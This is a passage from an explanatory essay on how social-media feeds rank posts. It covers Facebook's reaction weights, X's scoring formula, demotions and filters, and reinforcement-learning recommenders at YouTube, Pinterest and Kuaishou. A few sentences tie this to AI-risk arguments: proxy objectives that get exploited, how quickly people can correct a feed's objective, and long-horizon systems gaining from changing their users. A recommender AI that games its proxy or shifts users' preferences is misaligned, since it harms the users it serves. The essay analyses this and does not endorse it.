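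None of this evidence is conclusive. A political party has a reason to blame Facebook for its own attacks, and people could react angrily to misinformation under any ranking formula. The company's later corrections are more informative because staff could see what happened when the weights changed.

In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction, along with the other emoji reactions, from five likes to four. In 2020, it stopped using a prediction of how much further interaction a post would generate through reshares when ranking posts about civic and health topics. Staff wanted to extend this change to other posts, but Hagey and Horwitz report that Zuckerberg objected to doing so if it would materially reduce the company's "meaningful social interactions" metric. In September 2020, Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each.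 According to Merrill and Oremus, its data scientists then found that people saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook did not fall.

For three years, therefore, the weight on anger had caused some harm without measurably benefiting the company. It looks more like a mistake nobody had fixed than a trade of users' welfare for profit.

Setting one reaction's weight to zero did not remove the broader incentive. In the example with the 2018 points, the quarrel would still outscore the photo, 0.94 to 0.40, because most of its score comes from comments. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. In January 2025, Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would again treat political posts from accounts people follow more like other posts. Lars Backstrom,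 a Facebook vice president of engineering, had told the *Journal* that people will find some way to exploit any optimization, and that the company had a team working on the problem.

### Choosing weights by hand and by search

Zuckerberg set the direction of the 2018 change, but more often engineers and product managers propose a new weight, test it on a sample of users and keep it if the company's metrics improve. According to Twitter's notes on its 2023 ranker, staff first chose weights so that each action contributed about equally to the average score, then adjusted them periodically to improve platform metrics. X now also lets outsiders suggest changes, and Keith Coleman, its vice president of product, said in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* that its engineers would consider code submitted by the public.

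Adjusting weights one at a time is slow, and the weights interact. A higher reply weight may improve results only if the penalty for "not interested" is also stronger. Ten weights with five settings each have almost ten million combinations, and each test runs for days on a share of the platform's users.

Bayesian optimization is a way of searching with few tests. It treats the metric as an unknown function of the weights and fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any untried setting $\mathbf{w}$, the model gives an estimate $\mu(\mathbf{w})$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(\mathbf{w})$, which is small near settings that staff have tested and large far away from them. A simple rule then picks the next test:

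$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{next}}=\arg\max_{\mathbf{w}}\big[\mu(\mathbf{w})+\kappa\,\sigma(\mathbf{w})\big]$$

The number $\kappa$ controls how much the search favors unexplored settings. Suppose the model predicts that a reply weight of 6 will raise return visits by 0.22%, with an uncertainty of 0.05, and that a weight of 12 will lower them by 0.05%, with an uncertainty of 0.25. With $\kappa=2$, the two settings score 0.32 and 0.45, so the program tests 12 next. If 12 performs poorly, the result steers the search away from similar weights. The search can also enforce limits, such as rejecting any setting that is likely to increase reports.

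Companies have used this on real feeds. *Online Parameter Selection for Web-based Ranking Problems* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2018) describes a LinkedIn system that models the desired balance of several metrics as a function of the feed's control parameters and searches for the best setting. LinkedIn had fully deployed the system by the time of the paper. At Facebook, Letham and Bakshy combined live tests with a simulator (*Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, 2019). The simulator's results were biased, but adding them made the search learn substantially faster than it did from live tests alone.

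When an automated search sets the weights, people choose which weights may vary, within what range, for which metric and under which limits, instead of picking each value themselves. A higher reply weight may then mean only that the setting improved return visits, not that anyone judged replies to be valuable. The company can thus use the value formula to pursue a longer-term target, although the underlying ranking model still predicts only immediate responses. Reinforcement learning can also choose the weights, using rewards that arrive over a longer period.

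This search is limited compared with the kind of optimization that arguments about AI risk describe. It adjusts a few numbers in a formula that staff designed, and it can only test rankings of existing posts. It cannot add a new kind of action to the formula or change the app around the feed.

### An objective that people can edit

The objective of a feed with hand-set weights is unusually easy to change. The independent walkthrough *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) reports that the weights in X's May code are runtime switches, so staff can change them in production without redeploying the software. The next request that runs the scoring step uses the new weights. Sorting posts by score gives the program no reason or means to protect the old formula, even if the new one would rank the posts that used to come first last.

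People can replace a feed's hand-set weights in a day, which weakens the analogy with *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, where the worst result depends on the proxy staying fixed. But Facebook took about three years to remove the points for anger, despite an early warning from its own staff. Someone at the company had to find the problem, persuade colleagues that it mattered and accept a possible loss on a metric that executives cared about. Any argument that uses feeds as evidence that people can correct a bad objective should include that delay as well as the minutes it takes to edit a file.

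Changing the weights also can't immediately undo what creators have learned. If parties and publishers have hired people and built habits around provoking comments, they will keep producing that kind of material for a while.

Another limit is that the formula adds up weighted probabilities, so a high enough chance of a reply can make up for almost any other fault. Staff can choose better weights, but a plain weighted sum doesn't account for someone having had enough, so the twentieth infuriating post of an evening earns the same points per unit of reply probability as the first.

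Weights can also apply only to what the model predicts. X's table covers likes, replies, reports and seconds of viewing, but it has no entry for whether a post is true or whether the reader was still glad a week later to have seen it. Staff can use recorded actions as rough substitutes, as they do when they penalize posts that users are likely to report. For anything those actions miss, staff have to train a new predictor or adjust the results after the formula is applied.

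## How demotions and filters override the ranking

The order of X's feed depends on more than the weighted sum. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August 2026 code makes five adjustments to the scores, and a separate set of rules can then remove a post regardless of its score.

### Adjusting the scores

The first adjustment applies to posts whose negative terms outweigh their positive ones. The code squeezes their scores into a narrow band just above zero, so they keep their order but rank below everything else. Later steps multiply the scores, and a discount would raise any score that was still negative, helping the worst posts. For example, multiplying −0.04 by 0.75 gives −0.03.

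The second adjustment helps newcomers. It can move one post up to about fifteenth place if the post has fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. X may lose a little engagement by showing the post, but it learns how people respond to it.

The third stops one author from filling the feed. If $k$ posts by the same author already rank higher, the published percentages fit this multiplier:

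$$m_k = 0.25 + 0.75\times 0.5^{k}$$

An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. Antipov describes the same rule as a decay of 0.5 with a floor of 0.25, so every post keeps at least a quarter of its score, no matter how many the author has.

The fourth multiplies a post's score by 0.75 unless the post is an original, rather than a reply or repost, from an account the person follows.

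These factors can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example with the August weights, the useful explanation scored 0.044 and the provocative post 0.025. If the explanation came from a stranger, its score would drop to 0.033 and it would still rank higher. If it were also that stranger's second post on the list, its score would drop to 0.021, and it would rank below the provocative post if that came from someone she follows.

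*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a guide to the 2023 code, lists the same factor of 0.75 and the same percentages for repeated authors. X has since replaced the ranking model and claims to have eliminated most of its heuristics, but it kept these two and didn't change their numbers. Perhaps tests kept confirming the old values, or perhaps nobody tried to improve them.

The last adjustment reduces repetition among roughly the top 150 posts with a determinantal point process, a method for choosing a varied set. In its simplest form, the method gives two posts with similarity $s$ a variety value of $1-s^2$. An unrelated pair gets 1, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 gets 0.19, and two copies get 0. X balances variety against the scores with a setting of 0.65, where 1 would mean that only the scores matter. Antipov describes this step as making neighboring posts less alike. However, *A Like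 Is Worth 0.5* reports that the code then sorts the chosen posts by score again, so two similar posts can still appear side by side if both are chosen.

This step partly makes up for the ranking model scoring each post alone. It loses some predicted engagement on individual posts, although a varied feed may well get more engagement overall.

### Removing posts outright

The code selects 50 posts but shows only 35, because visibility rules run after the ranking and may remove some. The rules can allow a post, put it behind a warning or drop it, and once one rule drops a post, the remaining rules are skipped. Unlike a penalty in the value formula, a drop can't be offset by a high predicted chance that the person will reply.

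X filters posts more strictly when they come from authors a person doesn't follow. It skips 26 of the checks if the person follows the author. One of X's spam classifiers is tuned for high recall, so it catches most spam but also flags many innocent posts. Such mistakes do less harm in recommendations, because the person never asked to see that author's posts. Antipov also lists malicious links and some kinds of sexual material among the labels that can keep a post out of recommendations while followers still see it. An author whose posts are kept out this way still gets reactions from regular readers but stops reaching new readers.

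Users call this shadowbanning. In August, X began testing a tool that shows people the labels that might limit their reach (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). Some limits come from governments. The August code includes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, and *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the tool now covers such cases. Advertisers also have some influence, because the program that inserts ads can rearrange posts to place ads next to suitable material.

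Outsiders can read many of these rules but cannot tell how many posts the rules remove. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, notes that X withheld some rule files and replaced several severity cutoffs with the placeholder 9.99.

### Canceling credit for bait

Users who know that replies raise a post's score can ask for replies. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nikita Bier announced penalties for accounts that solicit engagement three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replies. X would remove them from its revenue-sharing program and consider suspending them. Bier also said X had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in one cycle. Without the total number of posts, that figure doesn't show how common copying was, but many people were clearly willing to try it.

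Those penalties apply to accounts, but on 19 November X added labels to its code that affect the score of a single post. People who follow the repository report that a Grok-based spam check assigns the labels to posts that push readers to reply, share or click. X says the feed ignores predicted replies when it ranks a post labeled for reply bait, and the labels for shares and clicks work the same way. If the provocative post in the example got the reply label, it would lose 0.100 points and fall from 0.025 to −0.075, in the bottom band.

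The labels probably affect people's feeds already, but the public code doesn't show this for certain. X first published them switched off. Since the early December release, the code has looked up the labels of the top 200 candidates whenever it builds a feed, but X hasn't published the final switch, which is inside the ranking step. X would have little reason to do all those lookups and ignore the results, though it could be recording what the labels would do before turning them on.

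Even if the labels work, they cover only bait that the classifier detects. "Reply and I'll follow you" is easy to spot, but a deliberately wrong claim about a popular film can attract just as many replies without asking for any.

### Facebook's demotions and retention

Facebook has a longer record with demotions, and leaked documents show some of their effects. The targets Cunningham lists are posts that beg for likes or comments, links to ad farms, copied material, and headlines that withhold or exaggerate what the article contains. Facebook also uses a signal called click gap, which draws on how much traffic a website gets independently of Facebook. A site that gets many clicks from Facebook but few from elsewhere is more likely to owe its traffic to the feed than to its reputation.

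People engage with such material and then regret it. Cunningham reports that in most of these cases, experiments confirmed that demoting it raised long-term retention.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the most informative test, known inside Facebook as the minimal integrity holdout. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality adjustments, of which the clickbait and ad-farm adjustments mattered most. After a month, the group was more active by most measures than people with the ordinary feed, and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, the group was less active than people with the ordinary feed.

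YouTube saw a similar reversal sooner. It lowered the scores of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

The two-year result comes from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the decline. The test also removed several adjustments at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. But both cases suggest that short tests make these demotions look worse than they are. Companies typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, when the YouTube demotion would probably still have looked like a loss. Ravi Iyer, who worked on these problems at Meta, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse numbers now for a benefit in two years (*Ranking Content On Signals Other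 Than User Engagement*, 2024).

### Low-quality and sensitive content

A demotion can serve the company's own goal or work against it. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content, such as clickbait, scams and misleading headlines, from sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship. Both tend to be engaging, but demoting low-quality content tends to help retention, while demoting sensitive content often hurts it.

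A formula from Cunningham's appendix shows why a company that cares only about retention should still penalize low quality. Let $e$ be a post's predicted engagement, $q$ its quality and $r$ its effect on retention, all on standardized scales. If they follow a joint normal distribution, the best estimate of $r$ is

$$E[r\mid e,q]=\frac{(\rho_e-\gamma\rho_q)\,e+(\rho_q-\gamma\rho_e)\,q}{1-\gamma^2}$$

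where $\rho_e$ and $\rho_q$ are the correlations of engagement and quality with retention, and $\gamma$ is the correlation between engagement and quality. Suppose that $\rho_e$ is 0.3, $\rho_q$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is −0.3. The best weights are then about 0.36 on engagement and 0.21 on quality. Quality gets twice the weight its own correlation would suggest, because ranking by engagement pulls in low-quality posts and something has to offset that. Even if quality had no correlation with retention at all, its weight would still be about 0.10.

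Demoting clickbait is therefore a way of optimizing better, even though it costs the company some engagement.

Sensitive content is different, because a company that cared only about retention would have no reason to demote it. Companies demote it anyway, and this is the only clear case of them sacrificing their own metric. The sacrifice seems small, though. Cunningham puts the effect of sensitive content on retention at around 0.1% or less, and the essay's summary table lists the correlation as zero, although the text describes it as positive. Content moderation often makes up about 5% of a platform's total costs, so companies may give up more in money than in retention.

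Companies demote harmful material partly because some executives feel a duty not to amplify it, and partly because it causes trouble with advertisers, app stores, regulators and journalists. But they don't want to be seen judging political speech. Cunningham says they often avoid this by penalizing engagement patterns associated with sensitive posts, such as a certain kind of sharing, instead of the posts themselves. X has written a rule of this type but left it switched off, according to people who follow its code. The rule would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post got more than seven reposts per 100 likes. X calls this pattern "negativity", but an appeal to find a missing child could easily fit it.

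### Restraint or repair

All this may be evidence that nobody ever let these systems maximize engagement without restraint. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, told Hendrix that nobody has ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. The corrections also seem strong enough to matter. When researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. A feed ranked purely by engagement would probably have more such material than a chronological one. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the ranked feeds in this comparison included quality adjustments, which could explain the result. If so, it is a mistake to blame or credit engagement maximization alone for what Facebook did in 2020.

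The same demotions can also be read as a list of failures. Ranking by clicks rewarded clickbait, so companies added a penalty for clickbait. Rewarding replies encouraged people to fish for them, so X wrote labels to cancel the reward. Each repair addressed one way of exploiting the objective, after people had already found it. The repairs often fell short. In 2019, after Facebook had introduced many of its demotions, an internal analysis by Jeff Allen found that troll farms ran a substantial share of its top pages and groups, mainly reposting copied material that had already done well. In 2021 and 2022, between 60% and 80% of Facebook's 20 most-viewed posts and links failed basic quality checks. The survey by Epstein and colleagues found provocative posts doing well on X in autumn 2024, when X already had its discounts and filters.

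Another internal Facebook analysis from 2019 found that low-quality posts had higher predicted engagement, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because demotion alone can create that pattern. If a feed penalizes low-quality posts, only the most engaging ones get through, so the low-quality posts that people see will be unusually engaging even if quality and engagement are unrelated overall. Cunningham says it is unclear from the document whether the analysis covered all available posts or only those that people saw.

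Cunningham gives two main reasons for the delays in fixing problems like clickbait. Predicting engagement is a well-defined problem, while quality is hard to measure, and companies were afraid of appearing to take sides. In 2020, Facebook told News Feed engineers to avoid words like "trust" and "quality" and to talk about user preferences instead. A company that wanted only retention should have fixed clickbait quickly, because the fix helped retention, so the slow response suggests poor optimization more than deliberate restraint.

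The penalties on low-quality content mostly corrected a bad proxy for what the company wanted, and over time they helped the company get it. The demotions of sensitive content are better evidence of restraint, because companies kept them even though they reduced retention. Some of that restraint came from outside pressure, though, so it may change if the pressure does.

Meta's decisions in 2025 fit this division, since it relaxed demotions that probably reduced retention somewhat and added to those that probably help it. In January, about two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the company had been demoting too much content that its systems predicted might break its rules. He said Meta was getting rid of most of those demotions and would require greater confidence for the rest. Meta also ended its fact-checking program in the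 United States, along with the demotions based on fact-checkers' ratings. Kaplan cited free expression and mistaken enforcement as reasons for the changes, and gave no figures on retention. Later that year, Meta announced new limits on the reach of accounts that post spam or repeatedly copy other people's work.

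## How far ahead feeds look: delayed labels and reinforcement learning

Facebook and YouTube ran long experiments, found that clickbait drives people away, and had staff write demotions by hand. A company can also train the ranking system on what happens later, so that it picks up delayed effects nobody has written a rule for. The time covered by these methods ranges from the next few videos to a week or more, and a method's name doesn't reliably indicate how far ahead it goes.

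### Waiting longer for the label

The easiest method keeps the ordinary prediction loss and changes what the model predicts. Pinterest, where people save pictures called Pins to their profiles, did this on its Related Pins page, which gets about half of the platform's traffic. Its engineers matched each save with the user's later visits to her own profile (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025, *Save, Revisit, Retain*). A save got a positive label if she tapped the Pin again that day or in the next six days, or if she scrolled past it on the day of the save. They stopped at a week because interest fades quickly. About 4.7% of saved Pins get a tap on the day of the save, and only 0.3% get one on the ninth day.

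Pinterest added an output to its ranking model for the probability that a person will save a Pin and revisit it. It also added a term for this probability to the value formula, with a weight 1.27 times that of a save. It tested the change for two months in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. Taps on saved Pins within a week rose by 1.18%, total time on Pinterest by 0.39% and the number of active users by about 0.1%.

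The model predicts at most a week ahead, and usually less. Same-day scrolls past a saved Pin were about a quarter as common as saves, while taps on later days were about 4% as common, so most of the positive labels came from the day of the save. The new term also changed what people saved. Topics that people often revisit, such as beauty and architecture, gained the most, while finance, health and quotes did worst. Revisits are also an imperfect proxy, because someone may get all they need from a health Pin in one reading.

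*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader version at the same company. To find behavior that precedes a lasting return, the team first took people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks, and checked what those who then became regular users had done just before. Raw counts were misleading, but after the team adjusted for how many Pins people had seen, skimming many topics predicted a lower chance of becoming a regular user, while saving Pins and following chains of related ones predicted a higher chance.

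They then gave each Pin credit for what its viewer did during the rest of the session:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,i-1}\,r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the value of the viewer's $i$-th later action, such as a save, a download or a screenshot, and $\gamma$ reduces the credit for actions further in the future. A Pin can therefore rank highly because of the later actions it leads to, which the one-step models in earlier sections don't allow. In tests on 1.5% of traffic over three to four weeks, rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly active users by 0.1%.

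The reward covers one session. The team linked it to retention through correlations found beforehand. For example, people come back about two hours sooner after sessions of more than five minutes. Keen users may both have longer sessions and return sooner, in which case lengthening a session would have little effect on retention. The small rise in weekly users suggests that the link is at least partly causal.

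Meta has tried asking users to predict whether they will return. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues showed people a video and then asked how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like it. They collected about 64,000 answers in 18 countries. Adding these answers to a model that predicts whether someone will return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers about whether the video had been worth the person's time didn't improve the model.

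Meta can't survey everyone about every video, so the team trained a simple model to predict the answer. If the predicted chance of a "likely" answer was above 76%, the video's score went up, and if it was below 38%, the score went down. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. The model still predicts an immediate response, because people answer the survey right after the video. Bakhshi and colleagues say their results don't establish any effect on users beyond the short test period.

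### Contextual bandits

A ranking model trained on logs learns only about items that the feed has shown. A contextual bandit deals with this by sometimes showing an item to gather data on it. Suppose 5% of viewers have liked an old video over 100,000 showings, and 4% have liked a new one over 50. With so few showings, the new video's true rate could plausibly be as high as 9.5%. A common bandit rule ranks each item by this optimistic estimate, so it shows the new video until its estimate falls below the old video's. X's reserved place for posts by little-known authors serves a similar purpose, though X uses a fixed rule.

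Bandits look ahead in the narrow sense that they give up some engagement now for better information later, but they don't account for how an item changes the person. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a bandit as a single-step decision problem, in which each new context arrives independently of what the system did before. If watching one horror film makes someone less willing to watch another that evening, the bandit treats the change of mood as unrelated to its earlier choice. Engineers can give a bandit a delayed reward, such as whether the person returns that week, but it still treats each choice as separate.

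### How the discount factor sets the horizon

Reinforcement learning drops that assumption and, as described earlier, trains the system's rule for choosing items, its policy, to maximize a discounted sum of rewards. From step $t$ on, this return is

$$R_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

We can see how the discount factor $\gamma$ changes the horizon with the earlier example of the viewer who likes the first episode of a series and then watches thirty more. Suppose each viewing is worth one point and she would otherwise have left.

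| Discount factor | Weight on the tenth later viewing | Credit to the first episode for all thirty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 8.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 25.8 |

With a discount factor of zero, the system optimizes only the immediate reward. With 0.75, the weights on all steps add up to four full steps, and with 0.99 they add up to a hundred.

The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. A factor of 0.75 makes anything more than a few minutes away almost worthless if a step is one short video, but it can cover several days if a step is a visit. Because visits come at irregular intervals, a YouTube experiment discounted by elapsed time rather than by number of steps, multiplying a reward at time $t_2$ by $\gamma^{(t_2-t_1)/c}$. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a visit a week later would keep 48% of its value if the time scale $c$ were one day, and essentially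 none if $c$ were one hour.

A longer horizon also gives a system more to gain from changing its users, which is why Carroll and colleagues worried about it.

### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) gives the most complete account of reinforcement learning in a large live recommender. The system is one of several candidate generators that propose videos for the YouTube homepage and the panel beside a playing video. A separate model ranks all the proposed videos.

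A recurrent neural network reads the user's history and summarizes it as a vector $s$, the state. Each of several million videos has a vector $v_a$. The policy gives every video a probability:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\,s\cdot v_a}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\,s\cdot v_{a'}}}$$

The reward for a video depends on clicks, watch time and other activity, and is zero if the user doesn't click. The return $R_t$ adds up the discounted rewards over the next four to ten hours, including those from later videos. REINFORCE, an algorithm from the early 1990s, then changes the network's adjustable numbers $\theta$ in proportion to

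$$R_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The second factor is the direction that makes the recommended video more likely in that state, and the return sets how far the update moves in that direction. A video followed by sixty points of reward gets an update six times as large as one followed by ten. The algorithm doesn't identify which video caused the later viewing. It relies on coincidences averaging out over a huge number of records.

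This rule assumes that the policy in training also chose the videos in the data. At YouTube, older versions of the policy and other recommenders had chosen most of them. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem using ten imaginary items, where item 1 is worth one point and item 10 is worth ten. The old policy favors the worst items, choosing item 1 ten times as often as item 10. Without a correction, REINFORCE learns to choose each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy chose it. So it favors items 5 and 6, and picks the best item less than 5% of the time.

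The off-policy correction multiplies each push by $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\beta(a\mid s)$, where $\beta$ is the probability that the mixture of old policies would have chosen the video. If the new policy would show a video ten times as often as the old ones did, each record of that video counts ten times. In the toy example, the corrected version learns to choose item 10. YouTube couldn't record $\beta$ directly, because other teams controlled many of the recommenders, so a second output of the network estimates it.

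A few rare videos with lucky outcomes could now dominate the training. The team therefore capped the ratio at $e^3$, or about 20.

The last change accounts for the fact that YouTube shows many videos at once. If the system draws $K$ times from the policy, a video's chance of appearing is $1-(1-\pi_\theta)^K$. Training on that chance instead of $\pi_\theta$ multiplies each push by

$$\lambda_K=K(1-\pi_\theta)^{K-1}$$

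With $K=16$, the multiplier is about 15.8 for a video with a probability of 0.1%, 3.3 at 10% and 0.08 at 30%. At 30%, the video is almost certain to appear, so the algorithm stops promoting it and leaves room for others. The derivation assumes that the user will interact with at most one video on the page, and that a video's return doesn't depend on the other videos shown with it.

The full update for each logged recommendation is proportional to

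$$\min\!\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\beta},\,e^3\Big)\;\lambda_K\;R_t\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

YouTube tested the parts one after another, each for several days. Adding some randomness to the recommendations and training on the results raised viewing time by 0.07%. The off-policy correction had no significant effect on viewing time, although people watched 0.53% more videos and the share of nominations going to less common videos nearly tripled. The top-$K$ correction raised viewing time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these gains don't add up to a total, because each improved version became the baseline for the next test.

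The 0.85% is the benefit of filling a page better. Both groups in every test used the same reward and horizon, so the tests don't measure what YouTube gained by looking several hours ahead instead of one click ahead.

### Pages, authors and weights

Another YouTube experiment did isolate that question. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, introduced SlateQ, which estimates the long-term value of a whole page, or slate. There are too many possible pages to learn about each one, so SlateQ assumes that a person picks at most one item at a time and that only the chosen item affects what happens next. The value of page $A$ in state $s$ is then

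$$Q(s,A)=\sum_{i\in A}P(i\mid s,A)\,\bar Q(s,i)$$

where $P$ is the chance that she picks item $i$, and $\bar Q$ is the engagement that follows if she does. A clickbait video with a 10% chance of a click and two minutes of later viewing contributes less than a documentary with a 6% chance and five minutes.

To train $\bar Q$, the program labels each clicked video with its immediate engagement plus the discounted value of the user's next visit, as estimated by an earlier copy of the same network. The network therefore learns to predict immediate and later engagement under the current feed. Sorting by those predictions changes the feed's behavior, and the network is then retrained on the new behavior. Ie and colleagues note that repeating this cycle is a form of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. Pinterest's supervised session rewards are close to this method.

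For three weeks, a small share of YouTube users got homepages from this system. The control group got theirs from the production ranker, which used the same network structure and inputs but predicted only immediate engagement. Throughout the test, sessions in the test group had significantly more engagement time. This is better evidence for the value of looking ahead than any of the REINFORCE tests, though it covers only time spent during sessions and doesn't show that people returned more often.

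Kuaishou, the company behind OneRec, has used reinforcement learning on the value formula. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, describe an earlier Kuaishou system, by Cai and colleagues in 2023, that learns the weights on the predicted responses. In this design the action is a vector of ranking weights:

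$$\text{score}(x,i)=\sum_a w_a(s)\,p_a(x,i)$$

The policy takes the user's state $s$ as input and outputs the weights, such as a high weight on likes for one person and on viewing time for another. Ordinary one-step models still make the predictions. The policy sets only a dozen numbers, which determine the order, instead of choosing among millions of videos. But it can only find rankings that some set of weights would produce. Because users' return visits are a slow and sparse signal, Cai and colleagues added more immediate rewards to guide the training.

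Li and colleagues' own system learns a single number for each pair of a user and an author, and uses it to raise or lower the existing ranking score. The rewards are clicks, proper views, follows and paid gifts. Each step lasts from one encounter between the user and the author to the next. Because that can be a long time, Kuaishou's logs contained the previous encounter only 47% of the time, so the team trained another network to predict the next state.

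In late 2024, Kuaishou tested this on its short-video feed with 20% of users. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. Li and colleagues say that a retention gain of 0.02% means millions of additional active users, but this seems too high. Even with a billion weekly users, 0.021% would be 210,000 people.

### Why the results differ so much

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the Pinterest framework that produced the largest gain in viewing. The framework trained a policy in a simulator, where an existing one-step model simulated the user. The policy was rewarded for predicted saves, with a discount factor of 0.75 per video. In a live test on 40 million users, the number of videos watched for at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%, more than a hundred times Kuaishou's gain in watch time.

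| System | Looks ahead | Compared with | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisit labels (Jiang and colleagues) | Up to a week | Same ranker without them | Active users +0.1% |
| Survey model (Bakhshi and colleagues) | The user's own forecast | Existing ranking | Sessions per user +0.030% |
| Top-$K$ REINFORCE (Chen and colleagues) | 4–10 hours | Earlier version, same reward | Viewing time +0.85% |
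| User-author values (Li and colleagues) | Repeated encounters | Existing ranking | Watch time +0.131%, weekly retention +0.021% |
| RecoMind (Ben Ayed and colleagues) | A few videos | Ranking by predicted saves alone | Long watches +15.81% |

The baselines explain much of the difference. RecoMind's baseline ranked videos only by how likely the user was to save them, which left plenty of room to increase watching. A policy rewarded for each predicted save also benefits from longer sessions, because they offer more chances to save. Saves, which RecoMind and its baseline were both designed to increase, rose by only 3.69%. Kuaishou's new method had to improve on a mature system that already balanced many predictions.

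The size of a gain also depends on the metric. People can easily watch a few more videos in a session, but most regular users will return next week whatever the feed does, so retention has little room to change. Metrics based on rare actions can show large percentage gains. Li and colleagues used their method to raise live-stream revenue by 38.64%, with a confidence interval from about 13% to 60%. Viewers send a gift in roughly one case in ten thousand, so a modest number of extra gifts is a large percentage increase.

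These systems also control different stages of recommendation. RecoMind's policy set the order of the candidates. The Kuaishou method only adjusted the scores of fewer than 300 videos that had passed the earlier stages, and YouTube's REINFORCE model supplied candidates for another model to rank. A later stage can discard or demote a good candidate chosen earlier.

Kuaishou trains OneRec with reinforcement learning, but Matveev and colleagues argue that this makes its recommendations agree with a reward model, in effect a ranker, and doesn't optimize long-term reward. OneRec can plan a whole list, but its time horizon is no longer than that of the model that scores it. If that model predicts immediate likes and viewing time, reinforcement learning only makes OneRec better at finding recommendations that score well on those short-term measures. OneRec's gains in watch time are therefore weak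 evidence that it optimizes long-term reward.

### What holds these methods back

Delayed rewards are extremely noisy. Suppose half of all users return the next day, and one video raises a person's chance of returning by a hundredth of a percentage point. By a standard rule for sample sizes, detecting that effect reliably would take about 400 million cases where the video is shown and 400 million where it isn't. Few videos are shown that often. A model has to pool evidence across similar videos and users, or use a quicker proxy such as saves, in which case any flaw in the proxy affects what the model recommends.

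Looking further ahead also makes logged data less useful. To correct a sequence of choices fully, the algorithm has to multiply the ratios for every step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, that session gets a weight of 1,024. If it is half as likely, the weight is less than a thousandth, so a handful of sessions would dominate training. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current video, which makes training stable, but the later rewards still reflect the old recommendations. The system learns which video to show now if the old policy chooses all the later ones, so it can't easily discover a plan that works only if it makes several unusual choices in a row.

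Matveev and colleagues, who work mainly at the Russian company VK, kept several of the ratios in a music recommender. They also used a model of the user to simulate possible futures and chose the song with the best predicted outcome. More simulation gave higher predicted rewards, but they tested all this on recorded data, and simulated users can be a poor guide to real ones. For example, the user-author method produced more than six times as much watch time as the ordinary ranker in Kuaishou's simulator, but the gain with real users was 0.131%.

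The large number of possible actions is another obstacle. RecoMind's simulator covered 100 million videos. Trying them at random would waste nearly every attempt, so the policy explored only among videos it already scored highly. In the live test, the policy chose from candidates from the existing retrieval system. Companies are also reluctant to experiment freely on users, since random choices on YouTube would probably include inappropriate videos.

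For these reasons, engineers keep new policies close to old ones. YouTube's cap limits how much training can favor videos that the old system rarely showed, and when the team raised the cap to $e^5$, viewing time fell by 0.52%. RecoMind's policy starts as a copy of the existing model and is trained on rewards computed from that model's predictions. Ben Ayed and colleagues regard this as a safety feature. Keeping each policy close to the last makes a sudden jump to a strange and extreme strategy unlikely, but it doesn't limit how far the system can move over time, because each new policy supplies the data for the next one.

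### How widely companies use them

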